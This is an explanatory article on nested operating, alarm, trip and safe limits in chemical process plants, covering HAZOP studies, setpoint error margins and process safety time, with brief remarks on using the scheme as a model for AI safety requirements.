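# Layered operating, alarm and trip limits in process plants, and their use as a model for AI safety properties

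## Why a plant has several limits on the same variable

A process plant, such as an oil refinery or resin works, makes or treats materials in bulk by passing them through vessels and pipes under controlled conditions. Its operators watch temperatures, pressures, flows and levels, and usually work with several limits on each important variable. These are a range in which the variable should stay, a value at which an alarm sounds, a value at which equipment automatically shuts the process down, and a value beyond which engineers consider operation unsafe. Engineers leave gaps between these values so that a small departure leads to a small correction rather than a shutdown.

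An AI safety requirement might take the same form, with several nested limits and a required response at each, instead of a single limit. This depends largely on whether anything measurable in an AI system gives warning before harm, as temperature does in a chemical reactor.

### A reactor that makes its own heat

Suppose a company makes a polymer in batches in a stirred steel vessel. The reaction is exothermic, meaning that it gives off heat. The European Commission's *MAHBulletin* (2016), a collection of lessons from chemical accidents, describes the usual procedure. Operators load the ingredients at room temperature, heat them while stirring, hold them at the reaction temperature until the reaction finishes, then cool the vessel and empty it. During the hold the plant has to remove heat, typically by running cold water through a jacket around the vessel. The company wants to keep the batch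 between 100 and 120 °C, a range that process safety consultants Jim Klein and Jim Thompson use as an example in *Process Safety Management Audits Find Confusion Common*, a 2021 Chemical Processing article on how companies document their limits.

The hazard is thermal runaway, which begins when the reaction produces heat faster than the vessel loses it. The surplus heat warms the mixture, which speeds up the reaction and produces still more heat. *Chemical reaction hazards and the risk of thermal runaway*, a leaflet from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), gives the rough rule that the reaction rate, and with it the rate of heat generation, doubles with every 10 °C rise. Heat removal grows only in proportion to the temperature difference between the mixture and the coolant.

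An example with invented figures illustrates the difference. The coolant is at 30 °C, heating and cooling balance exactly at 110 °C, and a fully open cooling valve removes three times as much heat as it does in its usual position. The example leaves out the gradual consumption of the ingredients, which is reasonable early in a batch.

| Temperature | Heat produced | Heat removed, valve in usual position | Heat removed, valve fully open |
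|---|---|---|---|
| 110 °C | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| 120 °C | 2.0 | 1.1 | 3.4 |
| 130 °C | 4.0 | 1.3 | 3.8 |
| 140 °C | 8.0 | 1.4 | 4.1 |

Opening the valve at 120 °C still brings the temperature down, but a few minutes later, above about 129 °C, it no longer does.

The pressure that develops during the runaway can cause catastrophic failure of the equipment, according to HSE's guidance on reaction hazards. High temperature does not usually destroy the vessel directly, but it may start a second reaction, the decomposition of the ingredients or the product, which adds more heat and sometimes gas.

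### From the normal range to the point of failure

Between 100 and 120 °C, the process control system, a computer that reads the thermometer and adjusts the cooling valve, controls the temperature without anyone intervening. The edges of this range are the operating limits. Once the temperature passes one of them, according to the Chemical Processing article, operators start troubleshooting, or the control system responds automatically, to bring the process back. The lower limit matters because a batch that runs too cold reacts slowly and leaves more unreacted material in the vessel. According to the European Commission bulletin, the temperature rise after a cooling failure is proportional to the amount of that material.

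An alarm sounds at the operating limit or a little beyond it. Mahoney, Koltsova and Brooks (2016), in *The Role of Process History in Reducing False Alarms*, recommend setting it at the edge of normal operation, because this gives the operator the most time to return the unit to normal, hold it in a degraded but stable state while maintenance staff deal with the fault, or shut it down more gently than the automatic equipment would. Many plants add a second, higher alarm on the same variable. Ogle and Walters (2021), in *Writing in the Margins*, argue that a facility has to know where it can tolerate temporary operation beyond the normal limits.

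The trip is set further out and acts automatically, without depending on the operator. HSE's *Control systems* describes trips as a defence that detects the onset of a hazard and acts in time to keep the process in a safe state or return it to one. The right action depends on the process. In a reactor with a continuous feed, a trip can close the feed valve. In the batch reactor, all the ingredients are already inside, so the trip has to act on the contents, for example by starting emergency cooling or injecting a chemical that stops the reaction.

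The next limit is the safe limit, beyond which operation is considered unsafe. It is a documented value, and unlike with the alarm and the trip, no device has to act when the process reaches it. The alarm and the trip must be set far enough inside the safe limit for their responses to finish before the temperature reaches it. There may be a buffer between the safe limit and the point where the worst consequences become possible, but according to the Chemical Processing article, in many cases there is none and harm is possible as soon as the process crosses the limit. A relief valve or bursting disk protects the vessel from excess pressure, a second variable, by opening at a set value and letting the contents out. If the relief device is too small or fails to open, the vessel ruptures.

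### Why one limit is not enough

If the company used a single limit and tripped the reactor at 121 °C, any disturbance that carried the batch slightly past its normal range would shut the reactor down, including the many that a small adjustment to the cooling would have corrected. Mahoney and colleagues say that setting off automatic safety systems can cause anything from minutes of degraded operation to a full plant trip that takes hours or days to recover from.

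A tight limit also loses its value as a warning. The same authors plotted a year of operating data from one process unit against its alarm limits and found that at least four variables were outside their limits for the entire year. Operators who face a permanent list of alarms tend to ignore it, and a new entry is hard to spot.

Suppose instead that the company picks 140 °C. At that temperature, on the invented figures above, the reaction produces nearly twice as much heat as the cooling can remove at full capacity. T2 Laboratories, a chemical manufacturer in Florida, regularly ran a real reactor at up to about 190 °C, although the solvent in the mixture decomposes at about 200 °C in the presence of strong bases, according to the ACS GCI Pharmaceutical Roundtable's *Further Analysis of the T2 Incident & Recommended Reading*. A general rule is to keep batch reactors at least 100 °C below the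 temperature at which a known runaway begins. In December 2007 T2's cooling failed. The reactor burst about ten minutes after the first report of a problem, according to EHS Today's *CSB: Inadequate Reactor Cooling System Likely Culprit in T2 Explosion*, a news report on findings by the US Chemical Safety Board (CSB), which investigates chemical accidents. The explosion killed four people and injured 32, according to a CSB presenter in *T2 Laboratories, Reactive Hazard Recognition*.

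A badly placed limit was only part of the problem at T2. The company had also not recognised the runaway hazard, and the vessel's pressure venting was inadequate. The ten minutes might be enough for an operator who knows what the signal means and has rehearsed a response, but they are very little time for one who first has to work out what is wrong.

With several limits, a plant does not have to choose between 121 and 140 °C, because each limit can have a response that suits its position. The early limit can be tight, since crossing it only takes some of an operator's attention. The later one can trigger an expensive response, since the process should rarely get there.

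Adding limits does not help when the variable itself is a poor guide. Mahoney and colleagues describe two air coolers working in parallel, each with a high-temperature alarm meant to reveal a stopped fan. One alarm was set just above the highest normal temperature and missed stopped fans in cool conditions. The other was set low enough to catch every stopped fan, but it went off so often in normal running that operators had reason to doubt it. No setting was right for either cooler, because a working fan on a hot day and a stopped fan on a cold one can give the same temperature reading. Mahoney and colleagues' remedy was to redesign the alarm around a different measurement, such as the heat that the cooler removes.

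### Layers of protection

Engineers call these successive responses layers of protection. In the reactor, the layers are, in order, the control system, the alarm together with the operator who answers it, the trip, the relief device, and emergency response (firefighting, evacuation, walls that contain a spill). The losses grow from layer to layer. If the operator corrects the deviation, the company loses almost nothing. According to the industrial software company Hexagon, some loss is unavoidable once the trip acts, though it should be largely economic and environmental.

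The layers exist because each of them sometimes fails. Under HSE's guidance on control systems, a company may not claim that an ordinary control system fails dangerously less often than once in 100,000 hours, or about once in eleven years. HSE also estimates that an operator in a well-designed system typically fails to take the correct action one time in ten. At these rates, a dangerous control failure gets past the operator about once in 114 years. If the trip then fails one time in a hundred (an assumed figure), the deviation gets past all three layers about once in 11,000 years.

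That multiplication is valid only if the layers fail independently, and it most often goes wrong because they don't. A power cut can stop both the cooling pump that the control system relies on and the emergency cooling that the trip calls for. HSE considers exothermic reactions particularly demanding for this reason, since the loss of a single utility may start the hazard. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers' *CCPS Process Safety Glossary* makes it part of the definition that the failure of one safety layer cannot compromise another.

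The textbook *Safety Instrumented Systems* uses the Bhopal disaster to illustrate rare events that people had wrongly assumed to be independent. The methyl isocyanate tank there had two temperature limits. Procedures called for keeping the contents refrigerated below 5 °C, and an alarm was set to sound at 11 °C. The tank also held more material than company rules allowed. The release killed an estimated 3,000 people.

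Layers can also be missing or too weak for the event. A runaway reaction in a batch of acrylic polymer killed one worker and injured 14, and the CSB found that the reactor lacked basic safeguards to prevent, detect or mitigate a runaway. In a resin plant accident that the European Commission bulletin covers, an operator appears to have loaded 30 tonnes of the reactive ingredient instead of the recipe's 20. The vessel's safety valve could not release pressure fast enough, and three people died.

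### Operating limits, safe limits and design limits

People most often confuse the operating limit with the safe limit. The operating limit marks where the company wants the process to run. According to AIChE's *Operating Limits*, such limits usually serve product quality or efficiency, though they may also incorporate safe limits. The safe limit marks where operation becomes dangerous. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) requires companies to document both, and its rule lists them under separate headings (eCFR, *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*).

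A design limit is the value that the equipment was built to withstand. The AIChE glossary treats safe limits and design limits as the same thing, which works when the equipment is the weakest point. In a reactor, the chemistry may set a lower limit. If a vessel can withstand 200 °C but its contents begin to decompose at 160 °C, the safe limit has to be below 160 °C.

Many companies also use the term "safe operating limit". Todd Stauffer, of the safety consultancy exida, defines it as the point at which troubleshooting stops and predetermined actions begin to bring the process to a safe state. The phrase does not appear in the OSHA rule, though British guidance uses it freely. The Chemical Processing article advises auditors to find out what each company means by it before judging whether the company complies. Companies do define it differently. *Safe Operating Limits / Integrity Operating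 Windows*, a presentation by the Canadian pipeline company Inter Pipeline, defines it as the maximum or minimum allowable value for a piece of equipment, and lists agreement on terminology among the company's current challenges.

The Louisiana Law Blog gives an example of this confusion. An operator never intends to run a vessel above 175 psi and so declares 180 psi its safe operating limit, although the equipment is rated well above that. This limit reflects the operator's intentions, but regulators want to know where the danger starts. Someone who sees the gauge at 185 psi cannot tell from that limit whether the vessel is about to fail or has plenty of strength left.

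*Don't Let Your Safe Operating Limits Leave You S-O-L (Out of Luck)* (Stauffer and Chastain-Knight, 2019) reports an exida survey of 150 safety practitioners from around the world. Asked which single piece of information mattered most in establishing safe operating limits, 51% chose either trip points and relief valve settings or normal operating limits. The other answers included design constraints and mechanical integrity limits, which describe what the plant can survive. The 51% combines two answers, so it does not show how many people made which mistake, and some respondents may have defined the term differently. Even so, about half of these specialists chose the wrong starting point. Engineers should work out the safe limit from the equipment and the chemistry, then place the trip inside it. If a company instead takes its safe limit from the trip setting, it cannot tell whether the trip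 is set too high.

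## How a HAZOP study finds which variables need limits

Before engineers can work out a safe limit, they must know which variables can cause harm. In the batch reactor, temperature is an obvious one, but it depends on the water supply, the stirrer, the recipe and the position of several valves. A large process may need hundreds of documented limits, according to Chemical Processing. Companies usually find the variables through a hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, in which a team goes through the plant's drawings section by section and asks how the process could depart from what its designers intended. In *Results Matter*, which compares HAZOP with a rival method, MacGregor calls HAZOP almost the universal choice in the United States.

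Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), a British company, laid the basis for the HAZOP method in 1963, according to Haugen and Rausand's *Risk Assessment*. Britain's Chemical Industries Association published a guide to it in 1977. Rushton, Gowers and colleagues surveyed ten offshore operators in *Hazard and Operability Study of Offshore Installations* and found that a large majority followed that guide with their own changes. The current international standard is IEC 61882, from the International Electrotechnical Commission. According to the consultancy Primatech (2017), the 2001 edition renamed some of the method's terms so that other industries could use it, and the 2016 edition added a worked example of a HAZOP on an operating procedure.

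### How the team works

The team needs people who understand the plant's design and people who run it. OSHA's rule requires at least one employee with experience with the particular process and one member who knows the method. The leader should have no responsibility for the process, according to Rausand (2005).

The leader divides the drawings into sections called nodes. A node might be a vessel, a pump or a length of pipe between two valves. For each node the team writes down the design intent, meaning what that part of the plant should do and under which conditions. It then combines guide words with the parameters that matter there, such as flow, temperature, pressure, level and composition. The guide words are "no", "more", "less", "as well as", "part of", "reverse" and "other than". "No flow" might mean a blocked pipe or a stopped pump. Primatech's table defines "other than" as something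 quite different from the intention happening, for example acid arriving in a water line. The team skips pairs that make no sense, such as "reverse temperature".

Each pair that makes sense is a deviation. The team asks what could cause it, what would follow, and which safeguards exist. If the safeguards look too weak, the team records an action and assigns it to a named person. The University of Idaho's *HAZOP* chapter describes the method as qualitative and intended to stimulate the participants' imagination, with the guide words supplying the structure.

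### The cooling jacket as a worked node

Suppose the team takes as a node the reactor's cooling jacket, from the water supply valve to the return line. The design intent is to pass enough water at 30 °C through the jacket to keep the batch between 100 and 120 °C while it reacts. The entries below, like the heat figures for this reactor, are invented.

| Deviation | Possible cause | Consequence | Existing safeguard | Variable and direction to limit |
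|---|---|---|---|---|
| No flow | Power cut stops the pump | Batch overheats, reaction runs away, vessel may burst | High-temperature alarm and trip | Water flow, low; batch temperature, high |
| Less flow | Dirt clogs the strainer | Runaway, or a hidden loss of spare cooling | High-temperature alarm and trip | Water flow, low; valve opening, high |
| More flow | Control valve sticks open | Batch runs cold and unreacted material builds up | Low-temperature alarm | Batch temperature, low |
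| Other than water | Heating steam leaks into the jacket | Jacket heats the batch | High-temperature alarm and trip | Jacket temperature, high |
| More temperature (of the water) | Cooling tower cannot keep up on a hot day | Water removes less heat | High-temperature alarm and trip | Water supply temperature, high |
| More pressure (in the jacket) | Someone shuts the return valve while the pump runs | Jacket fails, or water leaks into the batch | Relief valve on the jacket | Jacket pressure, high |

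In the "less flow" row, suppose the dirt cuts the jacket's cooling capacity by three quarters at any valve position. At 110 °C, a fully open valve now removes 0.75 units of heat instead of 3.0, while the reaction still produces 1.0. The batch warms up, and because heat production doubles every 10 °C, the cooling cannot keep up with the reaction. The team thus traces "less flow" in the jacket to "more temperature" in the reactor, then to rising pressure and a burst vessel. The water flow drops as soon as the strainer clogs, while the batch is still in the middle of its normal range, so a low limit on flow gives an earlier warning than a high limit on temperature.

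A milder blockage is harder to notice. If it cuts the jacket's capacity by half, the control system opens the valve further until the usual amount of water flows again, and both the flow and the batch temperature read normal. But a fully open valve can now remove only 1.5 units of heat at 110 °C. The temperature above which full cooling can no longer bring the batch back falls from about 129 °C to about 117 °C, which is below the upper edge of the normal range. An alarm at 120 °C would sound too late for extra cooling water to help. The valve's position reveals the blockage, so valve position needs a limit too.

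Each row gives the engineers a variable, a direction (too high or too low) and a consequence that the limit has to prevent. They also use the consequence to judge how strong the response should be. A cold batch may only need an operator's attention at first, whereas a loss of cooling may justify an automatic trip.

### Where the number comes from

The table does not show how low the water flow may fall. Hazard studies typically leave out the actual limits, and the Chemical Processing article refers auditors to the process safety information for them, which is the company's file on its chemicals, technology and equipment. For the jacket, the minimum flow would depend on the heat the reaction gives off, the rate at which heat passes through the vessel wall, and the pump's capacity.

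OSHA's rule requires a company to compile this file, including the safe limits, before it starts the hazard study. If the original technical information no longer exists, the company may develop it alongside the study. So the study often tests and extends an existing list of limits.

A study can also show that a number is wrong or missing. *Risk analysis of a distillation unit* (Taylor, Hansen and colleagues, 1982) describes an experiment in which a Danish national laboratory and a chemical company applied several hazard analysis methods to a real plant during its design. Early questions from the analysis led them to test a reaction that made the plant's product. The tests showed that the pressure could rise higher than they had thought if the temperature control failed and the bursting disk did not open, so they added a pressure gauge.

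Guide words do not give the size of a deviation either. The Danish team had considered that the product might freeze and block a condenser, but did not think it serious. Blockages were more frequent than they expected, partly because the warm water supply was sometimes cooler than they had assumed. Taylor and colleagues conclude that such methods can identify possible disturbances, but that their size and importance are hard to predict.

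### Checking the limits against the study

An auditor can compare a company's table of limits with its hazard study. Chemical Processing recommends finding every deviation in the study that leads to a hazardous event and checking that the table has a limit for the variable involved. If high level in a tank can cause a spill, for example, the table should have a high limit on level. The auditor also reviews the safeguards the study relies on. If the team counted on a high-flow alarm or a pressure relief valve, the table should have limits for flow or pressure.

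The two comparisons can give different results. Suppose the company's table covers only batch temperature and jacket pressure. Every alarm, trip and relief valve in the worked node acts on one of these, so the check on safeguards finds no missing limits. The check on deviations finds that water flow has no limit, even though low flow leads to a runaway.

The values should also be consistent with each other. The Chemical Processing article gives the example of equipment with a high-pressure safe limit of 100 psig (pounds per square inch above atmospheric pressure) and a relief valve that opens at 150 psig. Either the safe limit is lower than it needs to be, or the relief valve opens too late to protect the equipment.

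These checks require a full record of the study, which not every company keeps. Rushton and colleagues found that some offshore operators recorded only the deviations that led to an action, some recorded every hazard, and some recorded a result for every guide word. A record of the first kind omits any deviation that an existing trip already handles, so an auditor cannot see which events the trip has to handle.

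Even a full record does not help with a deviation the team never thought of. The deviation will be missing from the study and probably from the limits table too, in which case comparing the two documents will not reveal the omission.

### How much a HAZOP misses

In principle, the guide words cover every possible deviation from the design intent. Whether a study achieves this depends critically on the skill of the leader and the team, according to Rushton and colleagues. A team can also overlook a cause or consequence of a deviation it does discuss.

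A few researchers have tried to measure what HAZOP teams miss. In his dissertation, *On the reliability and validity of safety analysis*, Suokas compared independent analyses of the same object and checked HAZOP and another method against accident records. He found clear omissions and attributed them partly to the search's reliance on rules of thumb instead of a fixed procedure.

Suokas and Pyy (1988), in *Evaluation of the validity of four hazard identification methods with event descriptions*, collected 51 incident descriptions from seven Finnish process plants and 18 from an accident data bank. They then judged which contributing factors HAZOP and three other methods would have identified in a plant-wide analysis. They concluded that the methods would have identified 55% of the factors overall, with 66% for physical factors, 49% for human factors and 33% for management and information.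 Maintenance errors, design errors and operators' misdiagnosis of the process state were the hardest to identify. These percentages cover four methods, so HAZOP's own figure could be higher or lower, and they depend on the researchers' opinion of what a hypothetical study would have found.

Park, Pasman and Rogers (2018), in *Does a HAZOP reveal to us all the hazards*, report that studies that look back from accidents commonly find that the hazard analysis had identified only half of the important scenarios. Such studies probably make the method seem worse than it is, because a hazard that a team finds and the company fixes usually leaves no accident to count. Still, half is a poor result for a method meant to find the hazards.

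### Is it the method or the people using it?

MacGregor blames the HAZOP method for missed causes. He took three HAZOPs that oil and gas companies had commissioned and been satisfied with, and reviewed the same plants with Process Flow Failure Modes, in which reviewers follow the material through the plant and consider what happens when each component fails. The HAZOPs found 822 causes and the second technique found 1,682. For the largest plant, a unit that turns heavy oil into lighter products and coke, the HAZOP alone found 95 causes and the other technique alone found 1,024.

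MacGregor promotes the rival technique, and his totals count causes, many of which may lead to the same hazard or already have adequate safeguards. But some of the extra causes did matter. Causes that only his technique found led to 111 recommendations, and causes that only the HAZOP found led to 27, so neither review was complete.

One gap he describes concerns combined failures. The teams considered the failure of each pump and valve separately and assumed this also covered a power cut or a loss of the compressed air that moves the valves, but a power cut can stop several pumps at once. A team that works through one node at a time could record the loss of the batch reactor's cooling pump and the loss of its emergency cooling on different pages without connecting them. Taylor and colleagues also mostly studied single failures. Their criterion was that no single equipment fault or operating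 error should cause a release, and they looked at double failures only where they judged the failure probabilities especially high.

Fatigue may also be a factor. At MacGregor's first site, the HAZOP found 96% as many causes as the rival technique in the first node and 20% as many in the last. At the second site, though, the figure rose from 46% to 90%, so three studies are not enough to settle whether fatigue matters.

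Kaszniak (2009), in *Oversights and Omissions in Process Hazard Analyses*, a paper on CSB investigations, argues that companies keep misapplying hazard analysis techniques such as HAZOP and so leave hazards undetected or unappreciated. According to MacGregor's summary of that paper, a failure to identify credible causes was the most frequent contributing failure in 21 major US accidents between 1998 and 2008. Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, argues more broadly that HAZOP's assumptions about what causes accidents are no longer complete now that so much depends on computers. That objection would also apply to AI systems.

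Better prompts may help a team find more possible disturbances. Taylor and colleagues recorded 9 on one set of equipment using a basic form, and 19 on corresponding equipment in a second study, using a form with a printed list of common causes. The team had more experience by the second study, which may explain part of the difference. Automated HAZOP software may also help, but researchers disagree about how well it works. Park and colleagues cite a report of good success, while Cameron, Mannan and colleagues (2017), in *Process hazard analysis, hazard identification and scenario definition*, found the attempts not fully satisfactory.

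### Studying procedures as well as steady running

Many HAZOPs concentrate on normal operation, even though the CSB cites an estimate that process safety incidents occur five times more often during startup. Rushton and colleagues found that only some offshore operators studied startup, shutdown and maintenance separately, and judged some operators' procedures deficient in this respect.

In the Danish experiment, the HAZOP of the distillation unit covered seven nodes in a day and led to 12 changes, about half of which the designers would have made later anyway. A separate study of the 15-step operating procedure led to 23 more. At each step, the team asked what would happen if the operator acted too early, too late, on the wrong object or not at all, along with six other kinds of mistake. For example, the HAZOP had not considered that a valve might stay open from an earlier step, because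 the operating procedures were not available at that stage. A batch plant also has several normal states, and the team could only tell which one applied by reading the procedure.

Engineers now call a study of this kind a procedural HAZOP. Bridges (2022), in *Business Case for PHA of Procedures*, claims that the usual approaches for continuous processes find only 5–10% of the accident scenarios that may occur during startup, shutdown and maintenance on a running plant. His company, the Process Improvement Institute, leads HAZOPs for clients. It maintains that a HAZOP finds nearly all the major scenarios if it has an experienced leader, expert team members, and up-to-date drawings and procedures, and if the team separately studies the steps in startup, shutdown and online maintenance. This may well be true, but it is hard to test, because almost any missed scenario can count as evidence that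 a condition was not met.

A hazard can remain in the plant even after the team has found it. While starting up the Danish plant, engineers discovered that a single fault in the controller could open the valve at the bottom of the distillation vessel at any time and release boiling methanol. The team had noticed the general problem during the analysis, but the action sheet was ambiguous and they had only partly solved it. Taylor and colleagues recommend analysing the plant again after each solution.

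In the United States, OSHA's rule also requires a qualified team to update and revalidate the hazard analysis at least every five years, so that it matches the current process. OSHA's *Compliance Guidelines and Recommendations for Process Safety Management (Nonmandatory)* advise companies to document the assumptions behind each study and keep them for the next one. A later team can use operating experience that the original team lacked, for instance on how often a pipe blocks. That experience is much weaker evidence about rare events. Rushton and colleagues point out that about fifteen years of satisfactory operation would not be enough to show that a trip is acceptable, because the tolerable frequency of failure is so low.

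## How the safe limit and the margins inside it are calculated

A hazard study does not give the last value at which an alarm or trip can still be useful. Engineers calculate it by starting from the value at which harm becomes possible and moving back toward the normal operating range to allow for instrument error and response time.

### Where the outermost value comes from

The outermost pressure limit usually comes from the vessel. Its maker calculates a maximum allowable working pressure from the wall thickness and the strength of the steel, and stamps it on a nameplate. A sound vessel can normally hold a good deal more than this. T2 Laboratories, whose reactor exploded in 2007, had bought a second-hand vessel built for 1,200 psig. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *T2 Laboratories, Inc. Runaway Reaction* (2009), refurbishment cut the rating to 600 psig but hardly changed the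 pressure the vessel could hold.

Engineers use the rating anyway, because they seldom know the true breaking point. Akintoye and Harrow (2016) report in *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time* that when engineers at the company Amec Foster Wheeler are uncertain what conditions would cause an accident, they assume that it happens at the design limit.

The strength of steel also depends on temperature. The refining magazine PTQ (2025) describes a British refinery's new steam system, which sprays water into hot steam to cool it. The new pipes are made of an alloy designed for 480 °C, but they connect to existing carbon steel pipes designed for 280 °C. If the spray water fails, the steam can overheat the old pipes, so the high-temperature trips have to keep those pipes within their 280 °C limit.

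Below a certain temperature, ordinary carbon steel becomes brittle, and a crack that would stay small in a warm vessel can run through a cold one. Designers therefore specify a minimum metal temperature for a given pressure. Propane, for example, cools to about −42 °C when it boils at atmospheric pressure, so a sudden loss of pressure can chill a propane vessel far below the outdoor temperature. Operators then have to warm the steel before they restore the pressure.

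For flammable gases, the limit is a concentration. Methane burns in air only between about 5% and 15% by volume. A company that wants to stay below this range might set its limit at 1.25%, a quarter of the lower figure, because gas rarely mixes evenly and a detector measures only one spot. The range widens as the mixture gets hotter, so a figure measured at room temperature can be wrong for a hot vessel.

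Safe limits are harder to set for reactive chemicals, because a reaction does not start at one particular temperature. Chemists heat a small sample in a calorimeter, which measures heat release, and record the temperature at which they first detect the sample heating itself. This "onset" temperature depends partly on the instrument, since a more sensitive one detects self-heating at a lower temperature. A company that treats the onset as a sharp boundary may run a large batch just below it for hours while the reaction slowly speeds up.

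Some limits also change over the years as corrosion thins a wall. Companies manage this kind of slow damage with separate limits called integrity operating windows.

### Subtracting instrument error

Suppose engineers want a trip to act by 135 °C. If they set it at 135 °C and the thermometer reads 3 °C low, the trip acts when the actual temperature is 138 °C. They need to know how large such errors can be and how to add them up.

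The nuclear industry has published the clearest method. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Setpoints for Safety-Related Instrumentation* (Regulatory Guide 1.105, 2021) endorses an industry standard for the calculation. A 2014 draft with the same title explains the terms more fully, but the commission never adopted it.

The draft distinguishes the setpoint from the actual trip point. The setpoint is the value at which a trip acts during a test, or at which engineers intend it to act. The actual trip point is the value at which the trip acts in operation, which nobody can know exactly in advance. Engineers choose the setpoint so that the actual trip point will almost certainly fall on the safe side of the analytical limit, the value at which the plant's safety analysis assumes the protective action begins.

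Suppose the trip in the batch reactor from the earlier sections injects a chemical that stops the reaction, and the analysis shows that this works if injection starts before the temperature exceeds 135 °C. The error values below are invented.

| Source of error | Size | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer accuracy | ±2.0 °C | Random |
| Transmitter, which converts the thermometer's signal | ±1.0 °C | Random |
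| Drift over a year between calibrations | ±2.0 °C | Random |
| Thermometer loses heat along its mounting | Reads 1.0 °C low | Always the same direction |

Independent random errors rarely all reach their maximum in the same direction at once. Engineers therefore square them, add the squares and take the square root: √(2.0² + 1.0² + 2.0²) = 3.0 °C. The remaining 1.0 °C error always acts in the same direction, so they add it in full. The total is 4.0 °C, and the highest acceptable setpoint is 135 − 4 = 131 °C. Adding all four errors directly would have given a setpoint of 129 °C and caused more needless trips.

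The reduction in total error depends on the errors being independent, just as multiplying failure rates depends on the layers of protection being independent. Babcock & Wilcox's *Instrument Setpoint Methodology Topical Report* (2012), which describes the method for a proposed small reactor, adds errors with a common cause directly and then treats their sum as a single random error. If a hot room affected both the thermometer and the transmitter in the example, their combined error would be 3.0 °C, the total would rise to 4.6 °C, and the setpoint would have to fall to 130.4 °C.

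People disagree more about how to combine drift over time. The 2021 guide gives the example of a transmitter that may drift by 0.25% of its range every six months and stays in service for 24 months. Simple addition gives 1% over the four periods, which is right if the instrument drifts steadily in one direction. The square-root method gives 0.5%, which is right if the drift in each period is unrelated to the last. The 2014 draft called for simple addition, which is safer when nobody knows which case applies.

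### How certain the allowance has to be

An instrument maker can test only some of its instruments, and a small sample may understate how much the rest vary. The standard that the 2021 guide endorses therefore requires a "95/95" estimate for each random error, meaning 95% confidence that the estimated range covers at least 95% of all errors. With only ten test results, an engineer has to multiply the measured standard deviation by about 3.4, compared with 1.96 if the data were unlimited. If there is too little data for any statistical estimate, the engineer uses a bounding value and documents the reason.

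About half of the errors outside the 95% range make the trip act too early, which is harmless here. According to the 2014 draft, a trip at the highest acceptable setpoint therefore has at most a 2.5% chance of acting beyond the analytical limit because of measurement error. That figure excludes the chance that the equipment fails altogether. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the American industry's trade association, objected to the draft's requirement for a margin that permits only 2.5%.

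If the setpoint causes too many needless trips, the draft recommends better instruments or more frequent calibration, and strongly discourages reducing the margin. In the example, calibrating every six months would cut the drift to 1.0 °C and the total error to about 3.4 °C. The company would gain only about half a degree, because the thermometer's ±2.0 °C error would then dominate the total.

### Checking that the allowance still holds

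An instrument's error in service can differ from the calculated error, so technicians test the trip at intervals. In the example, a technician feeds the transmitter a simulated thermometer signal once a year and records the value at which the trip acts.

The plant can compare that value with an allowable value, the furthest the setpoint may have moved while still protecting the analytical limit. The gap between the allowable value and the analytical limit has to cover the errors that the test does not reveal. Here those errors are the thermometer's ±2.0 °C and the 1.0 °C of heat loss, so the allowable value is 132 °C. The same arrangement applies to a variable that is dangerous when low. Duke Energy's *License Amendment Request to Modify Technical Specification 3.3.1* proposes a low oil pressure trip at its Robinson nuclear plant, with a setpoint of 800 psig and an allowable value of 769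 psig.

The allowable value limits movement only in the unsafe direction. If a technician left the trip at 130 °C last year and now finds it at 127 °C, it passes the check because it would act early, which is safe. But it has moved by 3 °C, and drift and transmitter error together should have moved it by no more than about 2.2 °C. Either the instrument is faulty or the calculation underestimates its drift, and next year the error could go the other way.

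Plants had also calculated allowable values inconsistently. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission traced some past setpoint problems to the lack of a consistent definition, and reported that improper setpoints may let plants operate outside their licensed limits. Under the newer practice in the 2021 guide, the plant judges an instrument by how far its setpoint has moved in either direction since the last test. According to the draft, an engineer who is unsure about an error should overestimate it when choosing the setpoint but underestimate it when deciding how much movement is normal, because a tolerance that is too wide would hide a failing instrument.

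### Margin measured in time

A 4 °C allowance covers errors in the reading, but the process also keeps moving while people and equipment respond. Engineers therefore convert the remaining gap into minutes. Akintoye and Harrow use this formula:

process safety time = (value at which harm occurs − setpoint) ÷ rate of change

The rate at which a tank's level rises can be calculated from the flow into the tank and its dimensions. Rates of pressure and temperature change usually take more work to calculate. In *Applying Process Safety Time Concepts in Process Plant Applications*, Vestal and Falin use separate methods for an overfilling vessel, a pressure rise caused by excess heat, and a high temperature.

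The term "process safety time" has two meanings. The 2004 edition of IEC 61511, the international standard for automatic safety systems in process plants, measures it from the failure. Akintoye and Harrow quote that definition but start their own calculation at the alarm setpoint. Suppose a tank normally stands at 60% full, the alarm is at 80% and the trip at 90%, and a blocked outlet makes the level rise by one percentage point a minute. Under the IEC definition, the process safety time is the 40 minutes until the tank is full. Measured from the alarm, it is 20. PTQ also counts from the failure, and divides the 40 minutes into 30 until the level reaches the trip and 10 for the trip to work. An engineer who took the 40 minutes as the operator's time to respond would include 20 minutes before the alarm sounded.

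Whatever definition a company uses, the time available has to exceed the time needed to respond. An operator has to notice the alarm, understand it, choose a response and carry it out. A trip is much quicker, but its sensor, logic and valve all take time, and the pocket that holds a thermometer can add 5 to 40 seconds by itself.

### Three alarms on a xylene column

Akintoye and Harrow applied their method to the design of a plant that makes para-xylene, a raw material for polyester. The plant's recovery column is a vessel that separates a mixture of hydrocarbons by boiling it. They estimated each process safety time with the formula, then checked the estimate on a computer model of the column, its pipes and its valves, because real processes do not always change at a constant rate.

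They simulated three failures. They closed the valve on the vapour leaving the top of the column, which raised the pressure. They shut off the refrigerant to a condenser, which raised the temperature at the outlet of a gas compressor. They also stopped the feed while a faulty level transmitter left the drain valve fully open, which emptied the sump at the bottom of the column. They assumed that vapour would break through into the liquid pipework if the sump fell below 5% full.

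The table gives their settings, with pressure in barg (bar above atmospheric pressure). The last two columns show the fastest change that would still leave an operator 20 or 30 minutes to respond to a safety alarm. EEMUA 191, an industry guide to alarm systems, recommends this as the minimum response time.

| Variable | Normal | Alarm | Limit | Fastest change for 20 minutes | Fastest change for 30 minutes |
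|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Column pressure | 0.6 barg | 0.9 barg | 5.3 barg | 0.22 bar/min | 0.15 bar/min |
| Compressor outlet temperature | 62 °C | 80 °C | 120 °C | 2 °C/min | 1.3 °C/min |
| Sump level | 33% | 20% | 5% | 0.75 points/min | 0.5 points/min |

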